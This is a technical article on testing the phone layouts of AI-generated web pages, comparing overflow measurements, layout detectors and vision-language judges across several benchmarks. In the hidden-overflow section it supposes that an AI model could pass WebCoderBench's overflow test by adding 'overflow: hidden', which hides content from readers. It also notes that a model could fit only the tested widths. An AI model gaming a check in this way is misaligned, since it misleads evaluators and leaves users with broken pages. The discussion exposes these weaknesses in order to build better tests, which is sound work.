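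Lazy loading, where the browser fetches an image only when the reader scrolls near it, causes more trouble in phone screenshots. A single column makes the page longer, so more of its images start far below the visible area. A screenshot may show empty boxes at 390 pixels and none at 1,440, and a judge could blame the phone layout. Scrolling slowly to the bottom and back before taking the screenshot avoids this. It also triggers sections that fade in as the reader reaches them. Playwright can tell the page that the user prefers reduced motion, but this helps only if the page's code responds to that setting.

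The tester should reload the page at each width that counts towards the score. Some scripts measure the viewport only once, when the page opens, and draw a chart to fit it. If the tester loads the page at 1,440 pixels and then narrows it to 390, the chart may stay at its desktop size and overflow, even though someone opening the page on a phone would see a smaller one. Reloading 1,121 times is slow, so in a full sweep it makes sense to resize first and reload only at the widths where a fault appears.

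### Opening the menus

Guo and colleagues left out pages with collapsible menus, but a tester who includes such pages needs to see the links behind the menu button. *OpenSkillEval* has an AI agent click and navigate through each site, which provides screenshots of the site in more than one state.

A simpler script can handle most single pages. It looks for a visible button with a label such as "Menu" or with the attribute `aria-expanded`, which screen readers use to report whether a menu is open. The script captures the page with the menu closed, taps the button, waits for any animation to finish, and captures the page again. The menu's links should now be visible, inside the viewport and not covered by anything else.

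If nothing happens after the script presses a button to open a menu, the tester needs to check by hand before recording a failure, because the script may have pressed the wrong one. This is particularly likely when the only label is an icon of three lines. Each menu adds another capture at every width where it appears, so the 11-width plan might need 16 or 17 captures.

### Capturing the screen and the DOM

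A full-page screenshot shows the whole page in one image. It is the best way to check that no content is missing, but it can misrepresent what people see as they scroll.

A sticky header stays at the top of the screen during scrolling, but a full-page screenshot normally shows it only once, at the top of the page, where it may cover nothing important. An extra screenshot of just the viewport, taken halfway down the page, shows how much of the content the header covers. Suppose the example page pins its navigation bar. On a desktop with a viewport 800 pixels high, one 24-pixel line of links covers 3 per cent of the view. On a phone, where browser toolbars may leave a viewport about 664 pixels high, the two lines of links and the gap between them take up 72 pixels, or 11 per cent.

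Full-page captures can distort elements sized in viewport-height units. An opening banner with `height: 100vh` is as tall as the viewport. Some tools stretch the viewport to the length of the whole page before capturing it, so on a page 3,000 pixels long the banner can grow to 3,000 pixels and push everything else down. The result can look like a large blank area, which is also one of the genuine faults in WebCompat. On real phones, browsers usually calculate `100vh` as if the toolbars were hidden, so a button at the bottom of the banner may be out of sight when the page opens. An emulator without toolbars won't show this problem.

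The viewport's height also matters, because CSS treats a viewport as landscape when it is wider than it is high. Playwright's default viewport is 1,280 by 720 pixels. A tester who changes only the width to 768 gets a viewport of 768 by 720, which is landscape, while a tablet of that width is normally upright and about 1,024 pixels high. If the page has separate rules for landscape, the screenshot will show the wrong layout.

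A page needs a separate landscape test if people are likely to turn their phones sideways to use it, as they might for a video or a game. An iPhone 13 on its side has a screen 844 CSS pixels wide but only 390 high, and toolbars reduce the height further. A pop-up window 500 pixels tall fits when the phone is upright, but the user may be unable to reach its close button in landscape.

Long screenshots are also hard for a vision-language model to read. If a phone page is 6,000 pixels long and the model scales the image down to a height of 1,500, 16-pixel text shrinks to 4 pixels and a good page looks unreadable. Cutting the page into segments keeps the text at full size. *OpenSkillEval* uses segments 900 pixels high in addition to the full-page image, so this page would need seven. In work by He and colleagues, the AI agent that operates the test sites receives both a full-page screenshot and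 one of the current viewport.

The tester should save the DOM in the same state as the screenshot and include the position, size and visibility of each element, because the HTML alone does not record where the browser put anything. Since version 1.60, Playwright can add the position and size of each element to its text summary of a page. These are in CSS pixels, while a screenshot from an emulated iPhone 13 has three image pixels per CSS pixel in each direction. An element that starts 100 CSS pixels from the left of the page therefore starts 300 pixels from the left of the image.

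### What existing benchmarks use

The benchmarks differ in how many devices they cover and in what they record:

| Benchmark | Devices and viewport widths | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| WebCompat (Guo and colleagues) | iPhone 13 with two browsers (390), Pixel 7 (412) and six desktop browsers (1,280), all through BrowserStack | screenshot and DOM |
| WebCoderBench (Liu and colleagues), mobile test | iPhone 12 Pro (390), emulated in Playwright | horizontal overflow in pixels |
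| *OpenSkillEval*, phone and tablet test | iPhone 13 (390) and iPad 7 (810) | full-page screenshot and 900-pixel segments |
| Vision2Web (He and colleagues), static pages | desktop, tablet and phone, at the resolutions set by each task | screenshot to compare with the design for that device |

WebCompat has nine environments but only three widths, two of which are 22 pixels apart. This suits a study of differences between browsers. Of the three benchmarks with known widths, only *OpenSkillEval* would catch the navigation bar that breaks at widths from 801 to 899 pixels, because its iPad happens to be 810 pixels wide.

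Vision2Web gives the model the resolutions along with the designs. This makes the comparison fair, since each rendering has a design of the same size, but a model can also write a page that fits those three widths and breaks between them. To check whether a page is responsive, a tester should therefore include some widths that are not in the task.

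## Measuring breakage in the browser

Once a page has loaded, a program can find many layout failures from the positions and sizes of its elements, without a picture of the intended design or a vision-language model. The simplest check subtracts one number from another and detects one kind of failure, while the most thorough compare every element on the page across widths or devices.

### The horizontal overflow test

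The test for horizontal overflow uses two properties of the document:

```js
const root = document.documentElement;
const overflow = root.scrollWidth - root.clientWidth;
```

`clientWidth` is the width the browser used for the layout, and `scrollWidth` is the width of everything the reader could reach by scrolling sideways. If all the content fits, the difference is zero.

Suppose a page has three cards in a row, each with a minimum width of 300 pixels, and 20-pixel gaps between them. The row needs 3 × 300 + 2 × 20 = 940 pixels. It fits on a desktop, but on a 390-pixel phone it runs 550 pixels past the right edge. (Content that sticks out on the left usually doesn't count, because browsers don't let people scroll there on a page that reads from left to right.)

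Liu and colleagues use this test for the Mobile Device Compatibility metric in WebCoderBench. They take off one point for each pixel of overflow:

score = max(0, 100 − horizontal overflow in pixels)

The page with three cards scores 0, and a page that overflows by 15 pixels scores 85. Any overflow of 100 pixels or more scores 0, so a navigation bar that runs 186 pixels off the screen gets the same score as a photograph that runs 826 pixels off. The score also has little to do with how much harm the overflow does, since a page loses more points for an empty box that sticks out by 60 pixels than for a "Buy" button with its last 20 pixels cut off.

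The table shows the results for 12 language models. A z-score of 0.1 means a model's pages scored, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean for all pages. The overall ranking combines all 24 benchmark metrics and also includes two AI agents.

| Model | Mobile metric (z-score) | Overall rank (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex-High | 0.197 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.138 | 10 |
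| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.108 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 0.093 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 0.088 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | −0.059 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.063 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.101 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2 | −0.120 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | −0.127 | 12 |
| GPT-5-High | −0.286 | 1 |

With 1,572 pages per model, a gap of less than about 0.07 could be due to chance, but most of the gaps between the top and bottom halves of the table are larger. The three models that rank highest overall are all below average on phones, while GPT-4o, which ranks last overall, is third on phones, possibly because a plain page has fewer parts that can overflow. GPT-5-Codex-High does not fit this explanation neatly, since it has the best visual experience score as well as the best mobile score.

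### When the page hides its overflow

Now put the three cards in a wrapper with one style rule:

```css
.wrapper { overflow: hidden; }
```

The browser cuts off whatever sticks out of the wrapper, so the document's `scrollWidth` falls from 940 to 390 and the WebCoderBench score rises from 0 to 100. But the page is worse for readers, who could previously scroll sideways to the other cards. Now the first card is complete, the second shows only its left-hand 70 pixels, and the third is not visible at all. An AI model that revises its page until the overflow test passes could pass it by adding this one line.

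Liu and colleagues checked 50 scored examples by hand for each rule-based metric. That would confirm that the formula detects the fault as they define it, but their definition is unexpected horizontal scrolling of the whole document, and this page doesn't scroll horizontally.

A better test works out how much of each element is left after all the clipping:

```js
function lostWidth(el) {
  const box = el.getBoundingClientRect();
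  let left = Math.max(box.left, 0);
  let right = Math.min(box.right, document.documentElement.clientWidth);
  for (let p = el.parentElement; p; p = p.parentElement) {
    const mode = getComputedStyle(p).overflowX;
    if (mode === 'auto' || mode === 'scroll') return 0;
    if (mode !== 'visible') {
      const clip = p.getBoundingClientRect();
      left = Math.max(left, clip.left);
      right = Math.min(right, clip.right);
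    }
  }
  return box.width - Math.max(0, right - left);
}
```

This function returns 0, 230 and 300 pixels for the three cards. It returns 0 for anything inside a box that scrolls independently of the page, because the reader can swipe to see the rest. The result is approximate for absolutely positioned elements, which a parent's clipping may not affect.

Some clipping is deliberate. Guo and colleagues cite a background image cropped to fill the screen and a logo cut off by a tight container. A carousel also hides most of its slides until the reader presses an arrow. It is therefore best to run the function only on text, links, buttons and form fields, and to press any arrows before recording a failure.

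A page without the viewport meta tag can also pass the overflow test. In phone emulation both widths are 980, so the difference is zero and the page scores 100, even though the text is too small to read. The tester should check that `clientWidth` matches the device width before relying on any other measurement.

### Checks on individual elements

**Overlap.** Two rectangles overlap if they share some width and some height. Suppose the site's name on the example page spans 16 to 136 pixels across, and the links start at 100. They share 36 pixels of width, and they also share some height because they are on the same line. The program should skip pairs where one element is inside the other, since a heading always overlaps its own card. Captions on photographs and badges on icons cause false alarms, but most of these overlaps also exist on the desktop, so the program can report only overlaps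 that are new on the phone.

A program can test buttons more directly with `document.elementFromPoint`, which returns the topmost element at a given position. If the program scrolls a button into view and the function returns something else at the button's centre, a tap there will not press the button.

**Clipped text.** Each element also has the two widths used in the overflow test, along with `scrollHeight` and `clientHeight`. For the 40-pixel-high navigation bar whose links need 72 pixels, the two heights differ by 32 pixels, which the reader cannot see if the bar hides its overflow. Authors often shorten long titles on purpose with an ellipsis, so the program should report these titles separately.

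**Distorted images.** The browser records the natural size of each image file, so the program can compare the file's proportions with those on the page. For the photograph with the faulty `img` rule, the ratio of width to height is 2 in the file and 0.6 on the phone. A difference indicates distortion, except when the image has the rule `object-fit: cover`, which crops the picture to fill its box without stretching it.

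**Vanished elements.** The program lists the visible text, links and images at desktop width and looks for each one at phone width, including inside any open menu. An element in the DOM can still be invisible because of `display: none`, zero opacity or a position off the screen. Matching by text works better than by place in the DOM, because some pages have separate phone and desktop copies of the same menu and show one at a time.

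When a phone shrinks a page to 40 per cent, the browser still reports 16-pixel text as 16 pixels, so the program has to multiply the font size by the scale to get the displayed size. The sizes of buttons and links need the same correction.

### Accessibility thresholds

For some of these measurements, testers can take a threshold from *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2* (2023), the W3C standard usually known as WCAG. It grades its criteria A, AA or AAA, from the most basic to the most demanding. Three of them apply directly to phone layouts:

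| Criterion | Grade | Requirement | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflow (1.4.10) | AA | at a width of 320 CSS pixels, a page that scrolls vertically loses no information or function and needs no sideways scrolling | content that needs a two-dimensional layout, such as maps and data tables |
| Target Size, Minimum (2.5.8) | AA | targets measure at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels | targets with enough space around them, links in a sentence, controls with a large enough equivalent on the same page |
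| Target Size, Enhanced (2.5.5) | AAA | targets measure at least 44 by 44 CSS pixels | links in a sentence, controls with a large enough equivalent on the same page |

The 320-pixel width comes from desktop use as well as phones. Someone with poor eyesight who zooms a 1,280-pixel window to 400 per cent has 320 CSS pixels left for the layout. A page that passes at 390 pixels, the width of an iPhone 13, can still fail at 320. At 390 pixels, the example page's margins leave 358 pixels, which is enough for a form field with a fixed width of 340. At 320 pixels, the same field runs 36 pixels off the screen.

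The overflow test covers only one of the reflow criterion's two parts. The three cards in their wrapper need no sideways scrolling, but they still fail the criterion because the reader loses information.

The links on the example page are 24 pixels high, which just meets the AA minimum for target size but falls well short of the 44 pixels in *OpenSkillEval*'s instructions to the judge. A page can therefore satisfy the AA criterion and still lose marks there. Smaller targets can pass if they are far enough apart that a circle 24 pixels across, centred on each one, doesn't touch another target or its circle. Icons 16 pixels wide with 4-pixel gaps fail because their centres are 20 pixels apart and their circles overlap. With 10-pixel gaps, the centres are 26 pixels apart and the icons pass.

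WCAG sets no minimum font size, so a tester has to choose one, such as 12 pixels, and should apply it to every page.

### Following the layout across widths with ReDeCheck

All these checks examine one width at a time or compare two. ReDeCheck, a tool that Walsh developed with Kapfhammer and McMinn, records how the layout changes across a range of widths. It builds a responsive layout graph, in which each node is an element and each line describes how two elements relate.

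The tool builds the graph in four steps:

1. It picks the widths to sample. It takes both sides of every breakpoint in the CSS and adds evenly spaced widths in between. In one of Walsh's examples, these run from 320 to 1,400 pixels in steps of 60.
2. It loads the page at each width and reduces the DOM to a set of rectangles.
3. It works out which rectangles contain others, and how those that share a container line up. One card may be above another, for instance, or to its left with their top edges level.
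4. It compares the layouts at neighbouring widths. Where a relationship changes or an element appears or disappears, it searches for the exact width at which this happens.

For the example page, parts of the graph would look like this:

| Elements | Widths | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| First and second cards | 320–599 | first above second |
| | 600–1,400 | first to the left of second |
| First and third cards | 320–999 | first above third |
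| | 1,000–1,400 | first to the left of third |
| First and last navigation links | 320–591 | first above last |
| | 592–1,400 | first to the left of last |

The navigation links show why the search in step 4 is useful. Their layout changes at 592 pixels, a width no media query mentions, so the nearest sampled widths are 560 and 599. The last link is on a lower line at 560 and on the same line as the others at 599. ReDeCheck renders the page at the middle of that range, 579, where the link is still on the lower line. It keeps halving the range, through 589, 594, 591 and 592, until the two widths with different layouts are adjacent. This takes five extra renders, compared with 38 to test every width in between. The initial sample for this page has 23 widths.

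The tool searches between two neighbouring sampled widths only if their layouts differ. If two elements overlap only from 640 to 660 pixels, the layouts at 620 and 680 are the same, so the tool does not search between them. Walsh's claim that the graph can reveal failures at any width it models is therefore too strong for faults this narrow, unless they are next to a breakpoint.

The finished graph only describes the layout, so ReDeCheck needs rules to decide which changes are faults. With no design to compare against, it relies mainly on the assumption that a layout which holds at wider viewports is what the page's author intended. If two elements are separate in a wide window and overlap in a narrower one, it reports a collision. If an element fits inside its container and then sticks out as the window narrows, it reports a protrusion. It also treats a layout as a possible fault if it lasts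 for only a few widths and differs from the layouts on either side.

The alternative is to specify the intended layout. Galen, another testing tool, lets a tester describe where each element should be on each kind of device. Walsh rejected this approach as too much work, and it suits generated pages even less. Two models given the same request will probably use different elements and name them differently, so a specification for one page may not work on the other.

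The graph omits most of what makes a page readable. An early version recorded the width of each element, but Walsh dropped this after finding that a change in width alone never came with a visible failure. The graph also leaves out heights, colours and font sizes. These omissions were reasonable for pages that already adapted to the window. But when a generated page shrinks to 40 per cent on a phone, its elements keep their relative positions, so the graph would show nothing wrong.

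### Comparing a phone with a desktop using XCompat

Guo and colleagues designed XCompat to detect the kinds of failures they had found in generated pages. It uses two modules to compare a page's desktop rendering with its rendering on another device or in another browser.

The page-level module checks the viewport settings, the layout width, how much of the available width the content fills, and whether the page overflows sideways. It also checks the phone screenshot for a large blank area that isn't in the desktop one. It measures how much the elements overlap in each rendering and reports a failure if the difference is large. For the example page without its viewport tag, a layout width of 980 pixels on a phone should be enough to trigger a report.

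The element-level module matches each element on the desktop with the same element on the phone. It compares their proportions to find stretched images, and their visibility to find anything that has disappeared. The photograph has an aspect ratio of 2 on the desktop and 0.6 on the phone with the faulty `img` rule, so it should fail the proportion check.

XCompat marks the pair as incompatible if either module reports a failure. This catches failures that only one module detects, but it also keeps the false alarms from both.

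The table compares the detectors on the 408 test pairs, 99 of which had real failures. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Detector | Real failures found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeCheck | 65 | 125 | 0.342 | 0.657 | 0.450 |
| XCompat, page-level module only | 79 | 6 | 0.929 | 0.798 | 0.859 |
| XCompat, element-level module only | 19 | 2 | 0.905 | 0.192 | 0.317 |
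| XCompat, both modules | 88 | 8 | 0.917 | 0.889 | 0.903 |

The page-level module does most of the work, which fits the earlier finding that most failures affect the whole page. The other module adds nine real failures that the page-level one misses, at the cost of two more false alarms. Ten failures set off both. (The paper's text says that XCompat can detect 91 per cent of the issues, but that is close to its precision. It found 89 per cent.)

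ReDeCheck labelled 61 per cent of the pairs correctly, whereas a program that never reported a fault would have scored 76 per cent. But the comparison puts ReDeCheck at a disadvantage. Many of its 125 false alarms may be reports of unintended wrapping, which the annotators accepted. It also took only 0.068 seconds per pair, too little time to load a page at dozens of widths, so Guo and colleagues probably applied its rules to saved renderings. If so, the test measures how well those rules suit this task, but not ReDeCheck's main advantage, which is finding faults between the usual device widths.

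XCompat took 0.127 seconds per pair, excluding rendering, and had a higher F1 than the language models tested on the same pairs. For 100 pages at the 11 widths suggested earlier, rendering would take 37 minutes and the comparisons would add about two more.

### How far to trust XCompat's score

Guo and colleagues used 203 of their pages to decide what XCompat should look for and to set its thresholds, then tested it on the other 51 without further changes. F1 was 0.939 on the first group and 0.903 on the second, so the detector does not seem to depend on the pages used to design it.

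But the two groups have a lot in common. The same eight generators wrote the pages in both from the same pool of 60 designs, so the test pages may repeat designs that the researchers had already studied. The devices and the annotators' rules were also the same. If one generator leaves out the viewport tag nearly every time, a single check will find many of the failures in both groups. XCompat could do worse on pages from a new model that makes different mistakes, so a tester should label a sample of those pages by hand before trusting the figure of 0.903.

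The test set also has fewer independent failures than its 99 failing pairs suggest. A page that fails on one phone usually fails in all three phone environments, so those pairs probably come from about 35 pages. ReDeCheck's recall shows roughly how much the choice of pages matters. It was 0.904 on the larger group and 0.657 on the test set, although the tool was designed for neither.

WebCompat also tested whether its results depend on the exact thresholds. It moved the limit for viewport width from 800 pixels to 760 and 840, for the share of the width that content fills from 0.75 to 0.70 and 0.80, and for wide content on phones from 2.0 to 1.8 and 2.2. None of these changes altered any result. This is unsurprising for viewport width, because phones generally lay out a page at either about 400 pixels or 980, and few pages fall in between. That limit would need more care on tablets, which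 WebCompat leaves out. An upright iPad is 810 pixels wide, so a rule that treats any mobile layout above 800 pixels as a fault would reject every page shown on it.

Of XCompat's 19 errors, the eight false alarms came from elements that had moved by amounts too small for anyone to notice. The 11 missed failures were:

- five pages or parts of pages that extended past the screen, but not far enough to exceed the detector's cautious thresholds;
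- three desktop layouts that did not adapt to the phone, but whose main content was narrow and centred, so that it did not overflow;
- two stretched images and one blank area, all of them slight.

Each of these is a pair of renderings, so the same page may appear more than once. The simple overflow test might have caught some of the first five, because it reports an overflow of even one pixel. A tester who prefers false alarms to missed failures can run it alongside XCompat and look at the pages where their results differ.

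### Failures that measurements miss

A phone layout can be poor without being broken. If the example page keeps its three equal columns on a phone, it passes all the checks above, but each card holds only around 13 characters per line, which makes the text tiresome to read.

The order of the content can also be wrong. On a hotel's desktop page, the booking form may be beside the photographs, where it is easy to notice. On a phone, the same form may come after 12 photographs in a single column. Both layouts are geometrically sound, but some phone users will give up before they reach the form.

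Text inside an image has no font size in the DOM. If the 1,200-pixel photograph is a banner containing 24-pixel lettering, the lettering shrinks to about 7 pixels on the phone. A program that reads only the DOM will find an image with the right proportions and miss the shrunken lettering. Labels in many charts have the same problem because scripts draw the charts as pictures.

A program can also detect that the weather page has dropped its pollen count on phones, but not whether this matters to readers.

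Testers can add rules for some of these cases, such as a minimum of 20 characters per line, but each rule causes false alarms of its own. For example, a column of prices is easy to read with five characters per line, so the program would need another rule to exempt it.

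## Asking a vision-language model to judge each width

A VLM judge views a page much as a visitor does, so it might detect faults that measurements miss, such as the buried booking form on the hotel page. How well it detects them depends on what the tester shows it and asks it.

### What to show the judge and what to ask

A tester can send the judge one width per call or all the widths together. Separate calls prevent an attractive desktop rendering from influencing the phone score, but the judge may overlook missing content. If the judge sees all the widths together, it has to distinguish faults from ordinary reflow. A compromise is to send one width per call with a list of the headings, links, buttons and images that the page shows on a desktop. A script can copy this list from the DOM.

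The tester also has to choose whether the judge scores a page against a reference design, scores it against general criteria, or compares two pages. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn pictures of documents into HTML, shows the judge a reference image and two candidates without naming the models behind them. The judge compares the candidates on separate axes, such as global layout. The instructions allow parts of the page to move and ask the judge to look at how they are organised rather than at their exact coordinates. This approach would suit phone pages too. Comparisons work well for ranking models, but they don't show whether a page works, because one candidate can still win when both run off the side of the phone screen.

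Hiding the code from the judge keeps its assessment independent. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, uses one judge that reads the code of a web application and another that sees only the request and a screenshot, so that the second score reflects appearance alone. The same reasoning applies to layout measurements, because a judge that has been shown a program's overflow finding cannot confirm it independently.

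The reason to include the DOM is accuracy. *MUIAnno* (2026) tested how well multimodal models find the elements in screenshots of mobile apps. The models captured the rough layout better than the details, and the boxes they drew often only partly overlapped the real elements. To decide whether a button is 44 pixels high, a judge therefore needs the height from the DOM, or the tester can have a program check it instead.

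The judge can give one overall score or work through a checklist. The screenshot judge in *BoT-GRPO* gives a single score from 0 to 10 for how well the page does its task and how good it looks. An overall score can reflect faults that nobody thought to list, but a 6 could mean dull colours or a navigation bar half off the screen. With a checklist, the tester can compare each answer with a measurement and count the judge's mistakes by type.

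### OpenSkillEval: one score per device

*OpenSkillEval* uses one device per call, no reference design, screenshots alone and a single score. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, sees the pages of a site on a phone or a tablet and returns a score with a brief reason. The prompt describes each score:

| Score | What the judge should see |
|---|---|
| 5 | no overflow, adapted navigation, large enough touch targets and a clean reflow |
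| 4 | one or two minor problems, such as slightly tight navigation or a button partly cut off at the edge |
| 3 | an attempt at a responsive layout with noticeable problems, such as navigation that has not collapsed, text that needs sideways scrolling or several cramped elements |
| 2 | a badly broken layout, with overflowing content, unusable navigation or a desktop layout forced into the small screen |
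| 1 | no adaptation at all, so that the visitor has to zoom and scroll around a desktop-width page |

Concrete examples like these should make scores more consistent than a scale alone would. But the responsive example page could get a 3 on a phone because its five links wrap onto a second line instead of collapsing into a menu, even though many visitors would find those links easier to reach than links behind a button. The two lowest scores also overlap. A page without the viewport meta tag forces a desktop layout into the small screen, which earns a 2, and requires zooming, which earns a 1.

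Some of the criteria are hard to apply to a screenshot. The description of a score of 3 mentions the viewport meta tag, which is in the code. The touch-target rule requires at least 44 pixels, but a 44-pixel button is 132 image pixels high in a full-resolution iPhone 13 screenshot, and fewer if the model scales the image down.

The ten AI agents in the benchmark averaged between 4.02 and 4.56 for responsiveness. That gap is about as large as the usual variation between sites by the same agent. The averages look high next to WebCompat, where 68 per cent of generated pages failed, but the two studies tested different models, and the task files in *OpenSkillEval* ask for a responsive site by default. The agents may have written better phone layouts, or the judge may be lenient. Only comparing the judge's scores with ratings from people looking at phone screens could settle this.

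### Vision2Web: block by block against a design

Vision2Web uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview to compare each page with its design block by block. Perfect and nearly perfect blocks score above 0.5. A block scores 0.5 if it is in roughly the right place but noticeably misaligned, 0.25 if it is recognisable but far out of line, and 0 if it is missing or completely misplaced. The page's score is the average of its block scores.

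Suppose the phone design shows the three cards in one column with the photograph below them, and the model has written the version with three fixed 384-pixel columns. In a screenshot 390 pixels wide, the first card runs 10 pixels over the edge, the other two are out of sight, and the photograph is much too high on the page. The judge might score the blocks like this:

| Block | Score if each card is a block | Score if the cards form one block |
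|---|---|---|
| Navigation bar | 1 | 1 |
| First card | 0.5 | 0.25 for all three |
| Second card | 0 | |
| Third card | 0 | |
| Photograph | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The page is the same in both columns, but the score depends on how the judge divides it into blocks. Either division fits the prompt's instruction to use blocks that are neither too large nor too small. A tester could remove this variation by choosing the blocks from the design in advance and giving every judge the same list.

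### Neither judge has a separate validation for phones

He and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 randomly chosen designs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The judge's correlation with people had an average of 0.66 and a median of 0.80, while people agreed with one another at 0.78. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four pages gives a correlation of 0.80, so the judge did well on a typical design. The lower average means that it disagreed badly with people on some designs.

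Only 100 of the benchmark's 918 designs are the phone versions of its static pages. A random sample of 100 designs would include about 11 of them, so the judge could be much worse on phones than on desktops without changing the average much. He and colleagues do not report the correlation by device.

The human check in *OpenSkillEval* provides even less evidence about phones. Four researchers in natural language processing reviewed 100 outputs, split evenly among slide decks, websites, posters, charts and reports. They saw the judge's score and reason, and rated them from 1 (an unreasonable score) to 3 (a reasonable score and reason). The average rating was 2.86, and about 6 per cent of the judgments got a 1. People who see a score before forming their own view may accept it too readily.

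The pooled result could also hide a complete failure on responsiveness. Twenty of the 100 outputs were websites, and responsiveness is one of 21 qualities the benchmark scores across its five kinds of task. If the researchers rated each quality once for every output it applies to, they made 420 judgments, of which 20 (4.8 per cent) concerned responsiveness. All 20 could have been unreasonable without raising the overall share of unreasonable judgments above 6 per cent. This is unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

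*OpenSkillEval* also compared two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of 0.855 on 200 cases. If these cases also mix the five kinds of task, the models may agree partly because both score, say, reports higher than posters. When He and colleagues had four models judge 567 designs, all four ranked four systems in the same order, but some gave higher scores overall. A tester should therefore use one judge for the whole comparison and not borrow a pass mark from a study that used another.

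Average scores can overstate how closely two judges agree. *LongWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of long web pages, reports a correlation of 0.992 between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. That figure compares the average scores of only four systems, and one very weak system is enough to produce a nearly perfect correlation. The judges still disagreed about the order of the top two systems, whose scores were 0.03 points apart. Two models can also agree because they miss the same faults.

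### Do screenshots help?

The most direct test of models as judges of phone layouts comes from Guo and colleagues. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the 408 pairs of renderings in WebCompat's test set, and asked whether each pair was compatible. The models received the annotators' definitions of the failures, the names of the two environments and the DOM after rendering. In a second run, they also received both screenshots. With 99 real failures to find, the published rates give these counts:

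| Judge | Input | Real failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | DOM only | 80 | 9 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.5 | DOM and screenshots | 88 | 39 | 0.693 | 0.889 | 0.779 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DOM only | 80 | 8 | 0.909 | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | DOM and screenshots | 67 | 18 | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.728 |

With screenshots, F1 fell for both models. GPT-5.5 caught eight more failures, matching XCompat's 88, but raised 30 more false alarms. That is nearly four extra false alarms for each extra failure caught, which might be worthwhile for a tester who checks every report by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 13 fewer failures and raised 10 more false alarms.

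The same thing happened on the 1,624 pairs from the other 203 pages. GPT-5.5's recall rose from 0.828 to 0.899 while its precision fell from 0.926 to 0.733, and both figures fell for Claude Opus 4.8. The pattern is therefore not due to which 51 pages were in the test set, but the exact counts might be, because GPT-5.5's eight extra failures could come from as few as three pages.

Guo and colleagues suggest that full-page screenshots add visual noise. They think ordinary reflow, changes of scale and striking but harmless differences distract the models from the clear signals in the DOM, which include viewport size, element positions and overflow flags.

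This fits the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which reported almost as many failures as before (85 instead of 88) but was wrong more often. It fits GPT-5.5 less well. With the DOM alone, GPT-5.5 passed 319 pairs, 19 of which had real failures. With screenshots, it reported 38 more pairs in total. Picking 38 of the 319 at random would have found about two more real failures, but GPT-5.5 found eight. The screenshots seem to have given it some useful information as well as making it more likely to report a fault.

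Another study, *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that harmless differences cause the false alarms. It showed models 500 pairs of identical screenshots and asked for any differences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each invented a difference in only 0.4 per cent of pairs. The slightly newer models from the same families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, raised false alarms on 12.6 and 5.8 per cent of WebCompat's sound pairs when given screenshots. In those pairs, nearly everything differs between the phone and desktop renderings, and the model has to decide which differences are faults.

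Image size is another possible cause. *OpenSkillEval* found that full-page screenshots alone lost fine detail. If that happened here, a good phone page could look like one shrunk to fit the screen, and the extra false alarms would be mostly on phones. Guo and colleagues do not break down the false alarms by device.

They also did not run the models on screenshots alone, so the results show only that adding screenshots in this way did not improve on a DOM that already contained overflow flags, not how well a model judges a page by sight. Three more runs would help separate the explanations: one with screenshots only, one with full-size segments in place of full-page images, and one with the DOM and two blank images. If blank images also lowered F1, the harm would come from the longer input rather than the content of the images.

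The DOM-only runs have little practical use, since XCompat does the same job better and costs nothing per comparison. A vision-language model is worth paying for if it finds problems XCompat can't, such as the buried booking form or shrunken lettering inside a picture. WebCompat's labels have no separate category for either problem.

### Which defects models miss

The rest of *DiffSpot* tests how well models see small differences. Zhang and colleagues took web pages, changed one CSS property of one element on each, and kept the original and edited versions as a pair only if nothing outside that element had changed. They made 3,900 pairs, covering 13 properties at three levels of difficulty, and asked 13 models to list every difference.

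The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7 per cent of the changes. It found 60.5 per cent of the easy ones and 22.7 per cent of the hard ones. The results depended heavily on the property:

- Changes to how items are distributed along a row were easy to see, and the best model found 87 per cent of them.
- The best model at spotting altered wording found 70 per cent of the changes, probably because models can read the text.
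- No model found more than 27 per cent of the changes to the direction of a colour gradient.
- The median model found 13 per cent of the changes to rounded corners and 4 per cent of the changes to the space between lines of text.

The number of changed pixels did not predict which properties were hard, so a tester can't assume that a model will notice a fault just because it covers a large area.

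Vision2Web's scoring reserves 1 for a perfect match and gives 0.75 to a block less than two pixels out of place. Models with such limited visual precision cannot be relied on to tell the two apart. This matters less for pages that differ from the design in obvious ways.

*DiffSpot* offers less evidence about breakpoint failures. All its screenshots are 1,280 by 800 pixels, and Zhang and colleagues excluded any change that made other parts of the page move. A row of cards that runs off a phone screen is a much larger change than most of theirs, and models may detect it more easily.

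Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, tested some faults that are closer to layout failures. They planted violations of 19 design principles in generated pages, then gave a small vision-language model the HTML and screenshots of each page. They tested the model on 500 pages before and after training it to find such violations. These are its F1 scores for the principles most relevant to phone layouts:

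| Principle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Content fits its container | 0% | 92% |
| Spacing between similar elements is even | 4% | 94% |
| Buttons and links are at least 24 pixels in each direction | 42% | 84% |
| Visual weight is balanced across the page | 39% | 99% |
| Main buttons are large and close to what they act on | 3% | 36% |

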